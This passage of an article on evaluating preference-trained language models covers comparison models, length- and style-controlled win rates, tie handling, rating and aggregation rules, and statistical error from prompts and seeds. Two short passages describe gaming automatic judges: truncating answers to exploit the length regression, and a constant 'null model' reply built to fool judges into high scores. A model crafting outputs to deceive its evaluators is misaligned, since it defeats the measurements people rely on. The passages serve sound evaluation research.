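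Choosing a good comparison model can matter as much as choosing a good judge. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared all pairs of models, tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking ranged from 0.333 for the worst judge to 0.514 for the best, a difference of 0.181. For a single judge, the difference in tau between the best and worst comparison models was 0.181 to 0.305.

### Comparing the two methods directly

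To test whether a new method beats DPO, it is natural to compare it directly with the DPO model, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend. On AlpacaEval, this takes 805 verdicts, instead of the 1,610 needed to compare both models with a third. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the direct comparison takes 1,610. It also avoids the problem of using an unrelated third model. With three methods, judging all three pairs takes as many verdicts as comparing each method with an outside model.

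A direct win rate can't be compared with published scores, and it doesn't show whether both methods are good or both are poor. It makes sense to base the claim on the direct comparison and give the standard benchmark score for context.

For larger sets of models, Xu and colleagues recommend judging all pairs and fitting a single rating for each model to the results. If this is too expensive, the comparison model should be close in quality to the models being tested. For example, several methods trained from Mistral-Base should be compared with another fine-tuned model of about the same size rather than with GPT-4 Turbo. A small trial can help with the choice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used ten prompts and at least three tested models to estimate how informative each comparison model would be, and their estimates had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results.

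### The regression behind length control

Judges tend to favour long answers, so a method can gain points by making its model write more than the comparison model. Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt.

With the comparison model fixed, the predicted probability that model $m$ wins on prompt $x$ is

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(u_m + \lambda_m \tanh\big(\Delta_x / s\big) + v_m d_x\Big)$$

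- $u_m$ is the strength of the model relative to the comparison model.
- $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the comparison model's answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. $\lambda_m$ is the strength of the length effect for this model.
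- $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $v_m$ is how strongly the model's chances depend on it.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues remove the length term and average the predictions over all prompts:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(u_m + v_m d_x)\big]$$

For example, on a prompt where $d_x = 0$, a model with $u_m = -1$ and $\lambda_m = 0.5$ has a 35.0% predicted chance of winning if its answer is one standard deviation longer than the comparison model's. At three standard deviations, the chance is 37.7%. At equal length it is 26.9%, which is the value that goes into the length-controlled win rate.

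The researchers estimate prompt difficulty once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit $u_m$, $\lambda_m$ and $v_m$ separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. They also penalize large values of $\lambda_m$ to make the score harder to game. Someone could otherwise raise a model's score by cutting its answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the comparison model's and about as long, because the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so some of the unfair advantage remained.

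The correction can be large. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A DPO model from Snorkel that used the best of 16 samples had answers 28% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

### What the regression assumes

The formula uses the same $\lambda_m$ for how strongly length counts on every prompt, although an extra paragraph may help with a request for an essay plan and be useless in reply to a simple factual question.

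It also assumes that any link between length and winning that remains after controlling for the model and prompt difficulty reflects the judge's preference for length, not the quality of the longer answers. A third assumption, which Dubois and colleagues describe as a simplification, is that readers want to know how the models would compare at equal length.

The correction is least certain for a model whose answers are almost always longer than the comparison model's. Few prompts then have answers of similar length from both models, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Because $\lambda_m$ differs between models, the ranking of two methods can also depend on the length at which they are compared, which is set by the comparison model.

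To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models to be concise or to answer in as much detail as possible.

| Model and win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
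| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 15.2 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 12.1 |

Length control shrank the range from 41.4 points to 9.7 for GPT-4 Turbo, but by only 1.6 and 3.1 points for the other two models. Instructing Claude 2.1 to give more detail raised its length-controlled win rate by 5.0 points, more than SimPO's gain over DPO for either Llama 3 starting model. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the detail made the answers better or the correction missed part of the length effect.

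### CPO against DPO

Controlling for length can change which method wins. The preference method CPO, like SimPO, needs no reference model, and it adds an SFT term to its loss. These are Meng and colleagues' results for Mistral-Instruct.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 24.9 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| CPO minus DPO | 3.9 | −3.0 | 6.3 |

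A paper proposing CPO could have reported a clear improvement over DPO on two well-known benchmarks, while a paper using CPO as a baseline could have reported, from the same AlpacaEval 2 verdicts, that it is worse than DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO also beat SimPO for this starting model, by 22.6 to 21.0. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and suggested that Arena-Hard may favour long answers because it had no length penalty.

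The Llama 3 results contain similar reversals. For Llama-3-Instruct, CPO leads KTO 32.2 to 31.8 on the raw win rate but trails 28.9 to 33.1 with length control. For Llama-3-Base, a method called SLiC-HF leads KTO 13.7 to 12.4 on the raw win rate but trails 12.3 to 14.2 with length control. SimPO, however, beats DPO on both metrics for all four starting models.

### Style control

Formatting can influence a judge as well as length. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, added style control to its rankings of human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a Bradley–Terry regression with extra terms for style:

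$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_k g_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' strengths and $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in A's answer. The four features are the numbers of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. LMSYS then ranks the models by strength alone.

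Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to have more lists. The ranking changed depending on which features LMSYS controlled for. Claude 3 Opus moved from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, to 8th for formatting alone and to 10th for both. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th with either control alone and to 18th with both.

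Arena-Hard later got the same option. The table shows scores from two v0.1 leaderboards on the Arena-Hard-Auto project's page, both updated in November 2024.

| Model | Average tokens | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 691 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 354 | 37.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 861 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
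| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 585 | 20.6 | 19.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet goes from 6.8 points behind o1-mini to 7.1 points ahead. The two small Llama models also switch order, although their scores are too close to be certain of either order. The software can control for length, formatting, both or neither, so an evaluator can calculate four possible scores from the same set of verdicts.

The list of features has kept changing. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its search leaderboard to a plain Bradley–Terry rating in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, made partway through a conversation. These votes favoured the answer on the left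 and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. A correction that suits one kind of prompt or interface may therefore be wrong for another.

### When longer answers are better

Length control removes the advantage a model gains by repeating the question and adding empty summaries, but it can also remove part of a real improvement. If a method trains a model to show the steps of a calculation, for example, users may have a good reason to prefer the longer answers. LMSYS gives step-by-step explanations as an example of something that could increase both length and quality. Its regression uses votes on the answers the models happened to write, so it can't separate the effect of length itself from the effect of better content that also makes answers longer.

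The main evidence for length control is that it brings benchmark rankings closer to human ones. Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.07$). Xu and colleagues found a larger increase, from 81.4% to 95.0%, across 20 models. However, their human ranking already had style control, which gave some advantage to a benchmark that also corrected for length. Neither result shows that the correction is right for a particular pair of methods.

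There is also evidence that models can score well while padding their answers. *RLHF roundup*, an Interconnects newsletter post by someone who helped train a set of PPO models, calls those models "extremely yappy" despite their high length-controlled scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. It is therefore risky to assume that a judge prefers a longer answer because it is better.

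An experiment can separate length from quality better than a regression can. Researchers could have both models answer the same prompts under the same instruction about length, then check that the answers are equally long. They could also ask people whether the extra text in the longer answers is useful, or test both models on tasks where a program can check the result. The published scores for CPO and DPO on Mistral-Instruct aren't enough to separate the effect of length from that of quality. A reader who wants thorough answers and one who wants short answers could reasonably choose different methods.

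If a method leads on both the raw and the length-controlled win rate, its lead doesn't depend on whether the evaluation corrects for length. If the correction reverses which method leads, both win rates belong in the main results, along with each method's average answer length.

### A constant reply that scored highly

Correcting for length doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects useful answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same reply to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and a rating of 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Meng and colleagues' best SimPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%.

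The researchers designed this reply to fool the judge, and ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme. Still, the scores show that a judge can rate a useless answer above a good one on most prompts.

These scores are hard to reproduce because the GPT-4 Turbo judge has been retired, but newer judges may also be misled by a similar reply. Style control offers little protection, because a reply can mislead a judge without being unusually long or heavily formatted. Arena has had to protect its human votes too, and since September 2025 it has removed those of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. For a paper that relies on a model judge, publishing the answers is an easy safeguard, since anyone who opened the file would notice 805 identical replies.

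## Combining verdicts and benchmarks into one score

Evaluators combine a judge's verdicts on individual prompts into a score for each benchmark, and they may then combine several benchmarks into one ranking. Neither step needs new answers or verdicts, so an evaluator can try many combination rules in a few minutes. This makes it easy to check whether a gain depends on the rule, but also to pick the rule that favours one method.

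### Ties

Suppose that on 100 prompts method A wins 30, ties 10 and loses 60 against the comparison model, while method B wins 26, ties 20 and loses 54.

| How ties count | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As losses | 30.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| Left out | 33.3 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| As half a win | 35.0 | 36.0 | −1.0 |
| As wins | 40.0 | 46.0 | −6.0 |

Evaluations handle ties differently. AlpacaEval gives each model half a win when their answers are identical. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French chatbot arena, fits its ratings only to votes with a winner. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) counts ties as successes because it tests whether an answer is at least as good as a reference answer.

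Counting a tie as half a win makes sense if a tie is evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using about 160,000 votes from three public datasets in which 30% to 40% of votes were ties. They replayed the votes in order and had four rating systems predict each result. Leaving ties out of the rating updates raised prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict ties. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. Ties were 37% more likely on very easy prompts, but two models with similar ratings were barely more likely to tie than two with different ratings.

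A tie may therefore be more informative about the prompt than about the models. Even so, counting a tie as half a win is probably a better default for a benchmark than leaving ties out, provided that the evaluator also publishes each method's tie rate. It keeps every prompt in both scores, whereas leaving ties out in the example would score A on 90 prompts and B on a different set of 80.

### Refusals and missing verdicts

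*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, counts a model's refusal or empty answer as a loss but leaves out any pair of answers that the judge declines to evaluate. Leaving out these pairs is harmless if the prompt caused the judge's refusal, since every method faces the same prompts. But if an unsafe answer caused it, the method that wrote that answer avoids a likely loss. Benchmarks with fixed answers have a similar problem, because a strict scoring program may mark an answer wrong when a more lenient one would find the right number in it.

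Safety tests need to count two kinds of error because a model should refuse some requests and answer others. Janiak and colleagues measure how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Their safety score averages these two error rates with a third for harmful content, then subtracts the result from 1. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would make only the second kind of error and score about 0.67. That is higher than the 0.60 their usable SFT model scored on prompts unlike its training data.

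### Strong wins and uncertain wins

Arena-Hard's judge distinguishes clear wins from slight ones, and the evaluator decides how much weight to give the difference. Stanford AIMS Lab averages the verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives o1-mini 79.1% and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.4%. Both scores are well below those on Arena-Hard's own leaderboard, presumably because a slight win earns only part of a point on this scale. Here o1-mini leads by 7.7 points, compared with 6.8 on the leaderboard.

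AlpacaEval 2 instead uses the judge's probability that the tested answer is better. Suppose the judge gives method A a probability of 0.55 on 60 prompts and 0.05 on 40, and gives method B 0.95 on 40 prompts and 0.40 on 60. Counting each verdict as a plain win or loss puts A ahead by 60% to 40%, but averaging the probabilities puts B ahead by 62% to 35%. Averaging keeps information about close calls, and Xu and colleagues found that probabilities gave more accurate ratings than plain wins. But a judge can be very confident about a trivial difference, so a probability of 0.95 does not mean that one answer is much better.

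### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

When many models have played one another, evaluators often fit the Bradley–Terry model instead of reporting win rates. Let $W_{ij}$ be the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$. The fit finds the strengths $u$ that make the observed results most probable:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \hat u = \arg\max_u \sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} \log \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

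Only differences in strength affect the probabilities, so the evaluator can choose any zero point. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, for example with

$$R_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\, u_i$$

where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

If every method is compared only with the same model, its fitted strength is $\log\big(w/(1-w)\big)$, where $w$ is its win rate, so the methods keep the same order. More generally, the fit matches each model's expected number of wins to its actual number, so two models that face the same opponents equally often rank in order of total wins. The fit can change the ranking when models face different opponents. Suppose A beats model C 60% of the time, while B beats model D 50% of the time, and D beats C 65% of the time. B's rating is then 108 points above C's and A's is only 70 above, although A has the higher win rate.

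The original Elo system updates ratings after each game, so the order of the games matters. Suppose two models both start at 1000, A wins the first game and B the second, and each game can move a rating by at most 32 points. B finishes about 3 points ahead because it won last. Favoring recent results is reasonable for chess players, whose ability changes, but a trained model's weights stay the same. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the games at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings. The evaluator still has other choices to make, such as whether to reweight the votes so that models with few votes are treated fairly, an option in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* software.

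The basic model cannot represent ties. Each tie can be counted as half a win, but *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) prefers the Davidson model, which adds a parameter for ties. The Davidson model assumes that ties are most common between equally strong models, a pattern nearly absent from the votes Tang and colleagues studied. The basic and Davidson models also both force circular preferences into a single order.

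### Four methods and five rules

Combining benchmarks is harder, because their scores have different units and measure different things. The next table uses scores that Meng and colleagues published for four methods trained from Mistral-Instruct. SLiC-HF and ORPO, like CPO, add an SFT term to a preference loss, and R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
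|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 23.8 | **22.6** | 7.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 24.1 | 18.9 | **7.8** |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 20.8 | 7.7 |
| R-DPO | **27.3** | 16.1 | 7.5 |

The raw average adds the scores and divides by three. The standardized average first converts each score to standard deviations above or below the benchmark's mean, then averages the results. The other three rules use only each method's rank on each benchmark.

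| Method | Raw average | Standardized average | Average rank | First places | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | **17.97** | −0.17 | 2.83 | **1** | 4 (shared on MT-Bench) |
| SLiC-HF | 16.93 | 0.15 | 2.33 | **1** | 3 |
| ORPO | 17.67 | **0.26** | **2.00** | 0 | **2** |
| R-DPO | 16.97 | −0.24 | 2.83 | **1** | 4 (shared on MT-Bench) |

CPO wins on the raw average. ORPO wins on the standardized average, average rank and worst rank, but comes last on number of first places. A paper proposing either method could truthfully report that its method had the best overall score.

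The raw average favours CPO partly because MT-Bench scores run only from 1 to 10, so differences between methods on that benchmark barely affect the average. Multiplying the MT-Bench scores by ten, to put them on a scale of 100, would give ORPO the highest raw average. Standardizing the scores can give MT-Bench too much weight. It makes a difference of 0.3 on MT-Bench count as much as 5.6 points on Arena-Hard, although Meng and colleagues warn that small differences on MT-Bench may be random.

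SimPO is not in this table, but the two benchmarks also disagree on whether it beats CPO. CPO leads by 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, while SimPO leads by 8.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Counting first places gives a tie because each method wins one benchmark, but averaging the raw scores puts SimPO ahead by 3.35 points. For CPO to catch up in a weighted average, Arena-Hard would need about 84% of the weight.

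### How a third method changes the order of two others

Standardizing looks neutral, but it can make the order of two methods depend on a third. If $x_{mk}$ is method $m$'s score on benchmark $k$, and $s_k$ is the standard deviation across all the methods in the table, the difference between A and B on $K$ benchmarks is

$$\bar z_A - \bar z_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{x_{Ak} - x_{Bk}}{s_k}$$

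Adding a method changes each $s_k$ and therefore the weight of each benchmark. For Mistral-Instruct, DPO scores 2.7 points higher than SLiC-HF on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but 2.6 points lower on Arena-Hard.

| Third method in the table | Standard deviation, AlpacaEval 2 | Standard deviation, Arena-Hard | DPO minus SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 2.67 | 1.25 | −0.53 |
| CPO | 1.35 | 2.59 | 0.50 |

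IPO, another variant of DPO, scores poorly on AlpacaEval 2, which spreads out the scores there and makes DPO's lead count for less. CPO scores very well on Arena-Hard and has the opposite effect. An evaluator could therefore put either DPO or SLiC-HF ahead by choosing which baseline to include. Fixing each $s_k$ in advance, for example from an earlier set of models, prevents this.

Average rank has the same weakness. With only SimPO and CPO in the table, each ranks first once and second once, so they tie at 1.5. Among all ten Mistral-Instruct models, CPO is eighth on AlpacaEval 2, so its average rank is 4.5, while SimPO's is still 1.5.

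Economists who study voting know this problem well. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. They then apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine rankings into one consistent overall ranking. With at least three models and three tasks, no such rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

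- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any other model.

The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks, in which models 1 and 2 each have ten wins against the other models. They then add a fourth model, which model 2 beats on all nine tasks and model 1 beats on six. Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, although the order of the first three models has not changed on any task.

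A raw average satisfies independence, meaning that the order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are included, because it uses the scores themselves. However, the result depends on the units of those scores. Zhang and Hardt tested score-based benchmarks by mixing random labels into some tasks, which narrows the spread of scores without changing the expected order of the models. Across seven such benchmarks, the overall ranking was least stable where the tasks ranked the models most differently. In more than half of eleven rank-based benchmarks, adding weaker models could move a leading model by at least half the length of the leaders' table. An algorithm searched for these near-worst cases, so an ordinary change to the list of models would usually have a smaller effect.

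In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) look for cases where a consistent ranking is possible. They suggest pairwise majority, which ranks A above B if A does better on more of the metrics, so the result for A and B can't depend on a third model. In the table of four methods, ORPO beats each of the others on two of the three benchmarks.

Pairwise majority can produce circles, however, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics in results from the evaluation suite HELM and found at least one circle among three models in 51 of 57 subjects. Across the sets of models they tested, three accuracy metrics always gave a consistent order, while one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics did so 81% of the time. If there is a circle, they recommend checking whether one model still beats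 all the others and, if none does, reporting a shortlist.

### Five dimensions of alignment

Janiak and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model with four alignment methods and measured five qualities. Proactivity here means offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. Diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. The scores below are for prompts unlike the training data, with answers sampled at temperature 1. Higher scores are better, and the last column is the unweighted average of the other five.

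| Method | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.662 | 0.917 | 0.256 | 0.632 | 0.522 | 0.598 |
| PPO | 0.589 | 0.862 | 0.561 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.602 |
| KTO | 0.669 | 0.803 | 0.319 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 0.532 |
| ORPO | 0.621 | 0.712 | 0.441 | 0.227 | 0.559 | 0.512 |

DPO and PPO are almost equal on average, but they would suit different users. PPO's answers are far more concise, while DPO is more factual, safer and more proactive. Leaving conciseness out of the average would put DPO ahead by 7.1 points out of 100, and leaving proactivity out would put PPO ahead by 4.8. These two qualities partly conflict, because DPO's long answers lower its conciseness score but help it offer alternatives after a refusal.

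The judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety verdicts and 84.8% of proactivity verdicts. The large differences are therefore probably real for these models, but a difference of 0.004 in the average means very little.

### Uneven scores within one benchmark

A single benchmark's score is also an average over different kinds of questions. Suppose 80% of a science test is biology and 20% is physics. A model that scores 90% on biology and 50% on physics gets 82% overall, which puts it ahead of a model that scores 80% on both. If the two subjects had equal weight, the second model would lead by 80% to 70%.

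Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of evenness called Harmony. They group questions that a model treats similarly. Group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions, and the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$. With $\mu$ as the overall accuracy, $b$ as a scale for the differences and $k$ as the number of groups,

$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right], \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

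The values $p_i$ add up to 1. Harmony is 1 when the groups are the same size and the model is equally accurate on all of them, and it falls as accuracy or group sizes become uneven.

Harmony, which measures how even a benchmark is, varied widely across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks tested with 36 models. Biology questions dominated ARC-Easy, a school science test. Removing overly similar questions changed accuracy significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but had little effect on those with high Harmony. Harmony also rose for most of the training of two OLMo 2 models while their overall accuracy increased only slightly, so a nearly flat average can hide a real change in what a model can do.

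Harmony can't replace accuracy, because a model that is equally bad at everything can score 1. It also mixes uneven performance across subjects with uneven numbers of questions per subject. In the science test above, the model with 80% on both subjects would have a Harmony of only 0.72, because the test has more biology questions than physics questions. Results are easier to interpret when papers publish the accuracy and number of questions for each subject.

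### One number or a profile

A single combined score is justified when one method scores at least as high as another on every benchmark, because no reasonable way of combining the results can rank the first method lower. SimPO scores at least as high as DPO in all the chat benchmark results that Meng and colleagues published for their four main starting models. The way those benchmarks are combined therefore can't explain SimPO's lead, although any of the earlier choices still could.

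An average is also reasonable when several benchmarks measure nearly the same quality and rank the methods similarly, or when a team knows how much a point on each benchmark matters for its intended use. The team should fix the weights before seeing the results. If one quality has a minimum acceptable level, as safety often does, a threshold is better, because an average would let a high conciseness score offset dangerous answers.

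In other cases the right result is a separate score for each quality, as when the chat and static benchmarks favoured different DPO settings. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) discusses rankings that leave some pairs unordered when their criteria have no common scale. Such a ranking would leave the four Mistral-Instruct methods above unordered, because each beats every other method on at least one benchmark.

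## Random seeds, error bars and multiple comparisons

One method can beat another on a benchmark by luck. If researchers repeated a comparison under the same protocol, with new prompts, newly trained models and newly judged answers, they would measure a somewhat different gain. Error bars show how much a result might vary, but most published ones leave out the variation from retraining the models.

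### Four sources of noise

| Source | What would differ in a repetition | In the usual published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The benchmark would contain other questions of the same kind | Yes |
| Evaluation seed | The model would sample other answers | Yes, if answers were sampled |
| Judge randomness | The judge would reach other verdicts on some close calls | Yes |
| Training seed | Initialization and data order would lead to other weights | No |

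The usual confidence interval is calculated from the spread of one trained model's results across prompts. It includes random variation in the sampled answers and the judge's verdicts, because each prompt has its own answer and verdict. It does not include any consistent bias in the judge. It also omits variation between training seeds, because every result comes from the same weights.

### The standard error of a win rate

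The standard error of a score is its standard deviation over many imagined repetitions. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, with every verdict a plain win or loss, it is

$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 30% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/805} = 0.016$, or 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 26.8% to 33.2%. With the same win rate on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the standard error would be 2.0 points. AlpacaEval 2 averages probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses, so its true standard error is somewhat smaller.

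When two methods answer the same prompts, the calculation should use the difference on each prompt. Let $d_x$ be A's score on prompt $x$ minus B's, and let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of these differences. The gain then has the standard error

$$\text{SE}(\hat G) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores. The correlation is usually positive because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

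Suppose method A wins on 33% of 805 prompts and method B on 30%. Both win on 20%, only A wins on 13%, and only B wins on 10%. The paired standard error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 if the two scores are treated as independent. Even with the smaller paired error, the 95% interval for the 3-point gain runs from −0.3 to 6.3, so the methods could still be equally good.

Checking whether two methods' separate intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. In the example, the intervals would stop overlapping only at a gain of about 6.4 points, but the paired test can detect a gain of 3.3.

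The bootstrap gives a similar result without a formula. The evaluator draws 805 prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the gain, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the gains as the confidence interval. For a length-controlled win rate, the evaluator should also refit the regression each time. Each draw needs to use the same prompts for both alignment methods, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

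### The smallest detectable gain

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real gain of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the smallest detectable gain is

$$G_{\min} = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\text{SE}(\hat G) = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}(\hat G)$$

The first number is how many standard errors from zero a result must be to count as significant. The second allows for the chance that a real gain looks smaller than it is. With a paired standard error of 1.7 points, $G_{\min}$ is 4.7 points. SimPO's 6.4-point gain over DPO is larger than that, but many gains in later papers are smaller.

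In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of SimPO that learns only from tokens the model gives a below-average probability. They retrained SimPO as the baseline, and their method scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 1.8, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.3 points on four starting models. If the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.5, each gain has a standard error of about 1.6 to 1.8 points, so none is convincing alone.

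The four results are more persuasive together. If the methods were equally good, the new one would lead on all four models by chance one time in 16. It also led on all four models in raw win rate and on Arena-Hard, but those results come from the same trained models, so they aren't independent confirmation.

### Evaluation seeds on small tests

Evaluation seeds matter most when a benchmark has few questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 mathematics problems, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40. The paper calls such figures standard deviations in one place, but a standard deviation on 30 independent questions can't exceed 9.1 points, so it is safer to read them as spreads.

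Averaging over $K$ evaluation runs divides this standard deviation by $\sqrt K$. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, which would bring the standard deviation below 2.9 points. The papers they reviewed used from 1 to 64 runs.

They also found that the improvements reported for several small RL-trained models fell within the range of the starting model's scores across seeds. This is good reason to distrust a gain from a single run, but it is a strict test for scores that are already averages. A real difference between two 64-run averages can be smaller than the range of single-run scores.

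Averaging more runs doesn't make a set of 30 questions more representative. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, measured the sources of noise separately. Their method, CANON, trains a model without answer labels. The model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when shown a solution that reaches its own most common answer. Every score is an average over 32 samples per question. The first row below gives standard errors calculated from their 95% bootstrap intervals, and the other rows give the standard deviation of the trained model's score.

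| Source of noise | AMC 2023 (83 questions) | AIME 2024 (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (gain over the untrained model) | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Evaluation seed | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Training seed | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The choice of questions is by far the largest source of variation here. Averaging 32 samples removed most of the evaluation noise, and training on AMC took only about 13 optimizer steps, which probably gave runs with different seeds little chance to diverge.

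### Training seeds

Longer training can reverse this pattern. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 questions with greedy decoding. The models' accuracy barely changed. The researchers attributed this to the training data and built five more datasets before they thought to retrain one configuration with only the seed changed.

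| Training seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Every difference between datasets or recipes that the researchers had been trying to interpret was smaller than that range. They put the sampling error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and describe training variation as roughly twice as large.

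That ratio is uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The scores also look more like two typical runs and one failure than ordinary scatter. The experiment used SFT, and preference training may vary less. Still, the experiment shows that a confidence interval that accounts only for variation across questions can be much too narrow.

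Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many training runs per method they would need to detect a gain $\Delta$ when the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$:

$$R \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

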